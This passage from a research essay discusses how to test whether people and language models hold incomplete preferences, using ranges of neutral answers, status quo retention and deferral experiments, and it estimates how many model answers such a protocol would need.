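In the other, they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20, which should move the range up. For example, someone who thinks the unknown urn's chance of winning is between 33 and 47 percent might have given the neutral answer when the known urn's chance was 35, 40 or 45 percent. With the higher prize, she might give it at 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent. Participants gave it significantly more often at 55 and 60 percent. The average number of neutral answers rose from 2.1 to 2.6, but this difference was not statistically significant.

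These results are stronger evidence for a range without a ranking than a single neutral answer would be. However, each main analysis included only 35 to 40 people after the researchers excluded those who had made clearly inferior choices. People might also give repeated neutral answers because they like randomisation, a possibility that the later version of the study tested.

A researcher can make the same check with the fund. If the range runs from 5 to 20 hectares for ten paintings, the same exchange rates imply a range from 6 to 24 hectares for twelve. The range widens from 15 to 18 hectares, but its upper end is still four times its lower end.

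How the choice rates change inside the range matters too. Suppose the wetland wins 2 percent of the time at 5 hectares and 98 percent at 20. If the chooser used one noisy scale based on the logarithm of area, the wetland's win rate would rise smoothly, reaching about 15 percent at 7 hectares and 84 percent at 14. If the chooser picked at random throughout the range, the rate would be 50 percent at both sizes. About 15 answers at either size would usually be enough to tell the difference.

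A flat stretch with sharp edges is strong evidence against ordinary noise on one scale, though a mixture of two orderings with different exchange rates would also produce this pattern. A smooth rise is less conclusive, because it is also produced by a chooser with conflicting scales and shifting weights, like the idealised person in Benavoli and colleagues' proof.

### Keeping the option already held

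The theory of incomplete preferences suggests that keeping a default option is another sign of incomparability. Truman Bewley's model of choice under uncertainty includes such a default and an inertia condition. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) explains that under this condition, the chooser leaves the default only for an alternative it prefers under its incomplete ranking. If it cannot rank the two, it keeps the default.

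Such a rule has a practical purpose. A fund that freely swapped projects it could not rank might exchange a 10-hectare wetland for ten paintings, then exchange the paintings for a 9-hectare wetland, leaving it with less than it had at the start. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate and reasonably keep the status quo when choosing between them.

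Economists often explain attachment to the status quo by assuming that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this assumption makes it impossible to judge whether a person's decisions leave her better or worse off. He points out that unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. Gerasimou (2015) derives both status quo bias and deferral from one generally incomplete preference that does not depend on what the person owns.

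A researcher could test a language model by telling it that the fund already has one project and may exchange that project for another at no cost. The predictions below are again an original synthesis. The last two columns describe a chooser that ranks A and B as equal but adds a bonus to whatever the fund already has.

| Fund has | Offer | Incomparability, keeps what it has | Tie, no bonus | Tie, small bonus | Tie, large bonus |
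|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Keeps | Either | Keeps | Keeps |
| B | A | Keeps | Either | Keeps | Keeps |
| A | A+ | Swaps | Swaps | Swaps | Keeps |
| A | B+ | Keeps | Swaps | Swaps | Keeps |
| B | A+ | Keeps | Swaps | Swaps | Keeps |

A single complete ranking, with no bonus for the option already held, cannot explain both keeping A when offered B+ and keeping B when offered A+. The first choice would mean that A is at least as good as B+ and therefore better than B, while the second would mean, by the same reasoning, that B is better than A.

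This test doesn't require a pair on which the model's choices split evenly. A model that always picks the wetland under ordinary forced choice might still keep the paintings if the fund already has them, which would suggest that its usual answer follows a tie-breaking rule. The test also works at temperature 0, although the researcher should vary the wording.

The main problem is that default effects can produce the same behaviour. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes a foundational experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, in which 486 students strongly preferred the status quo. Xiao and colleagues later repeated four of its scenarios and found strong support for the effect in three. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020), the effect was strong enough to make the average subject switch from avoiding risk to seeking it.

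Offering A+ to a fund that has A can reveal a large general bonus for keeping the current option, because a chooser with that bonus would refuse even the extra hectare. But the bonus might be larger when a swap changes the kind of option than when it changes only the size. A chooser that had this bonus and considered the wetlands and paintings tied would swap A for A+ but refuse every exchange between wetlands and paintings, which is also what incomparability predicts.

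The researcher can separate these explanations by asking the same questions when the fund has neither project. Neither project then gets a bonus for being the current one, so a chooser that ranks A and B as equal should pick A+ over B and B+ over A. If a model cannot rank the projects, these improvements should not settle its choice.

A language model may also read "current plan" as a recommendation. The researcher could state that a coin toss decided which project the fund received. The option to keep that project could appear first in half the questions and last in the other half.

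### What published protocols combine

Apart from Cettolin and Riedl's, most combined protocols for people let them avoid choosing and also check the choices they do make. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested paid postponement and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a plan to measure the range over which people defer in lists of choices between lotteries, and to test whether that range changes when the same choices are presented as gains or losses.

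Deferral alone has at least two explanations. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment that charged people €0.50 or £0.50 for putting off a choice. It hypothesized that people might defer because they had no most preferred lottery, or because finding it would take too much effort. A list of improvements is only of limited help in distinguishing these explanations, since a difficult comparison can remain difficult over many steps.

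Halevy and colleagues asked people to state the chance of winning each of two bets on shapes, and also to choose between the bets. Someone with a single probability estimate should give two exact chances that add up to 100 percent, and should randomise between the bets only if both chances are 50 percent.

Suppose she instead gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets and randomises evenly between them. Halevy and colleagues show that even very general models of complete preferences with a liking for randomisation cannot explain this combination. Such preferences could explain one of these answers more easily than all three together, so the experiment needs the whole set. No similar calculation exists for wetlands and paintings, because their values do not have to add up to a fixed total.

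Nielsen and Rigotti came closest to step 5 by offering separate neutral answers and also asking the same people to make forced choices. People took longest to respond when they said they did not know how they ranked two gambles. Halevy and colleagues similarly found that people tended to take longer when they stated a range.

In Gerasimou's experiment, people who had to choose took an average of 7.6 seconds to select both options from a pair and 5.8 seconds to select one, although the extra click may explain part of the difference. For a reasoning model, a researcher could record the length of the reasoning text instead, but should compare it with the model's reasoning length on hard questions that have a correct answer, because long reasoning may only mean that the comparison is difficult.

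For language models, Ajayi and colleagues' ladder study already combines direct checks of each improvement with comparisons of successively improved statements against fixed ones, in both orders. They also tested whether a statement's step on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices. For about 95 percent of ladders, the real steps predicted those choices better than randomly shuffled steps did.

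But the study did not select pairs that split evenly, improve the fixed statements or offer neutral answers. No published experiment on a language model appears to run the whole sequence. The forced-choice part would take about 1,000 answers for each pair:

| Step | Answers |
|---|---|
| Screening | 40 |
| New answers to confirm an even split | 214 |
| A+ against A, and B+ against B | 118 |
| A+ against B, and B+ against A | 428 |
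| Eight larger or smaller versions, 30 answers each | 240 |
| Total | 1,040 |

At that rate, the 420,000 calls that Ajayi and colleagues made for each model would cover about 400 pairs. The test would need more calls to screen pairs, because most do not split evenly, and to allow for correlated answers to the same wording.
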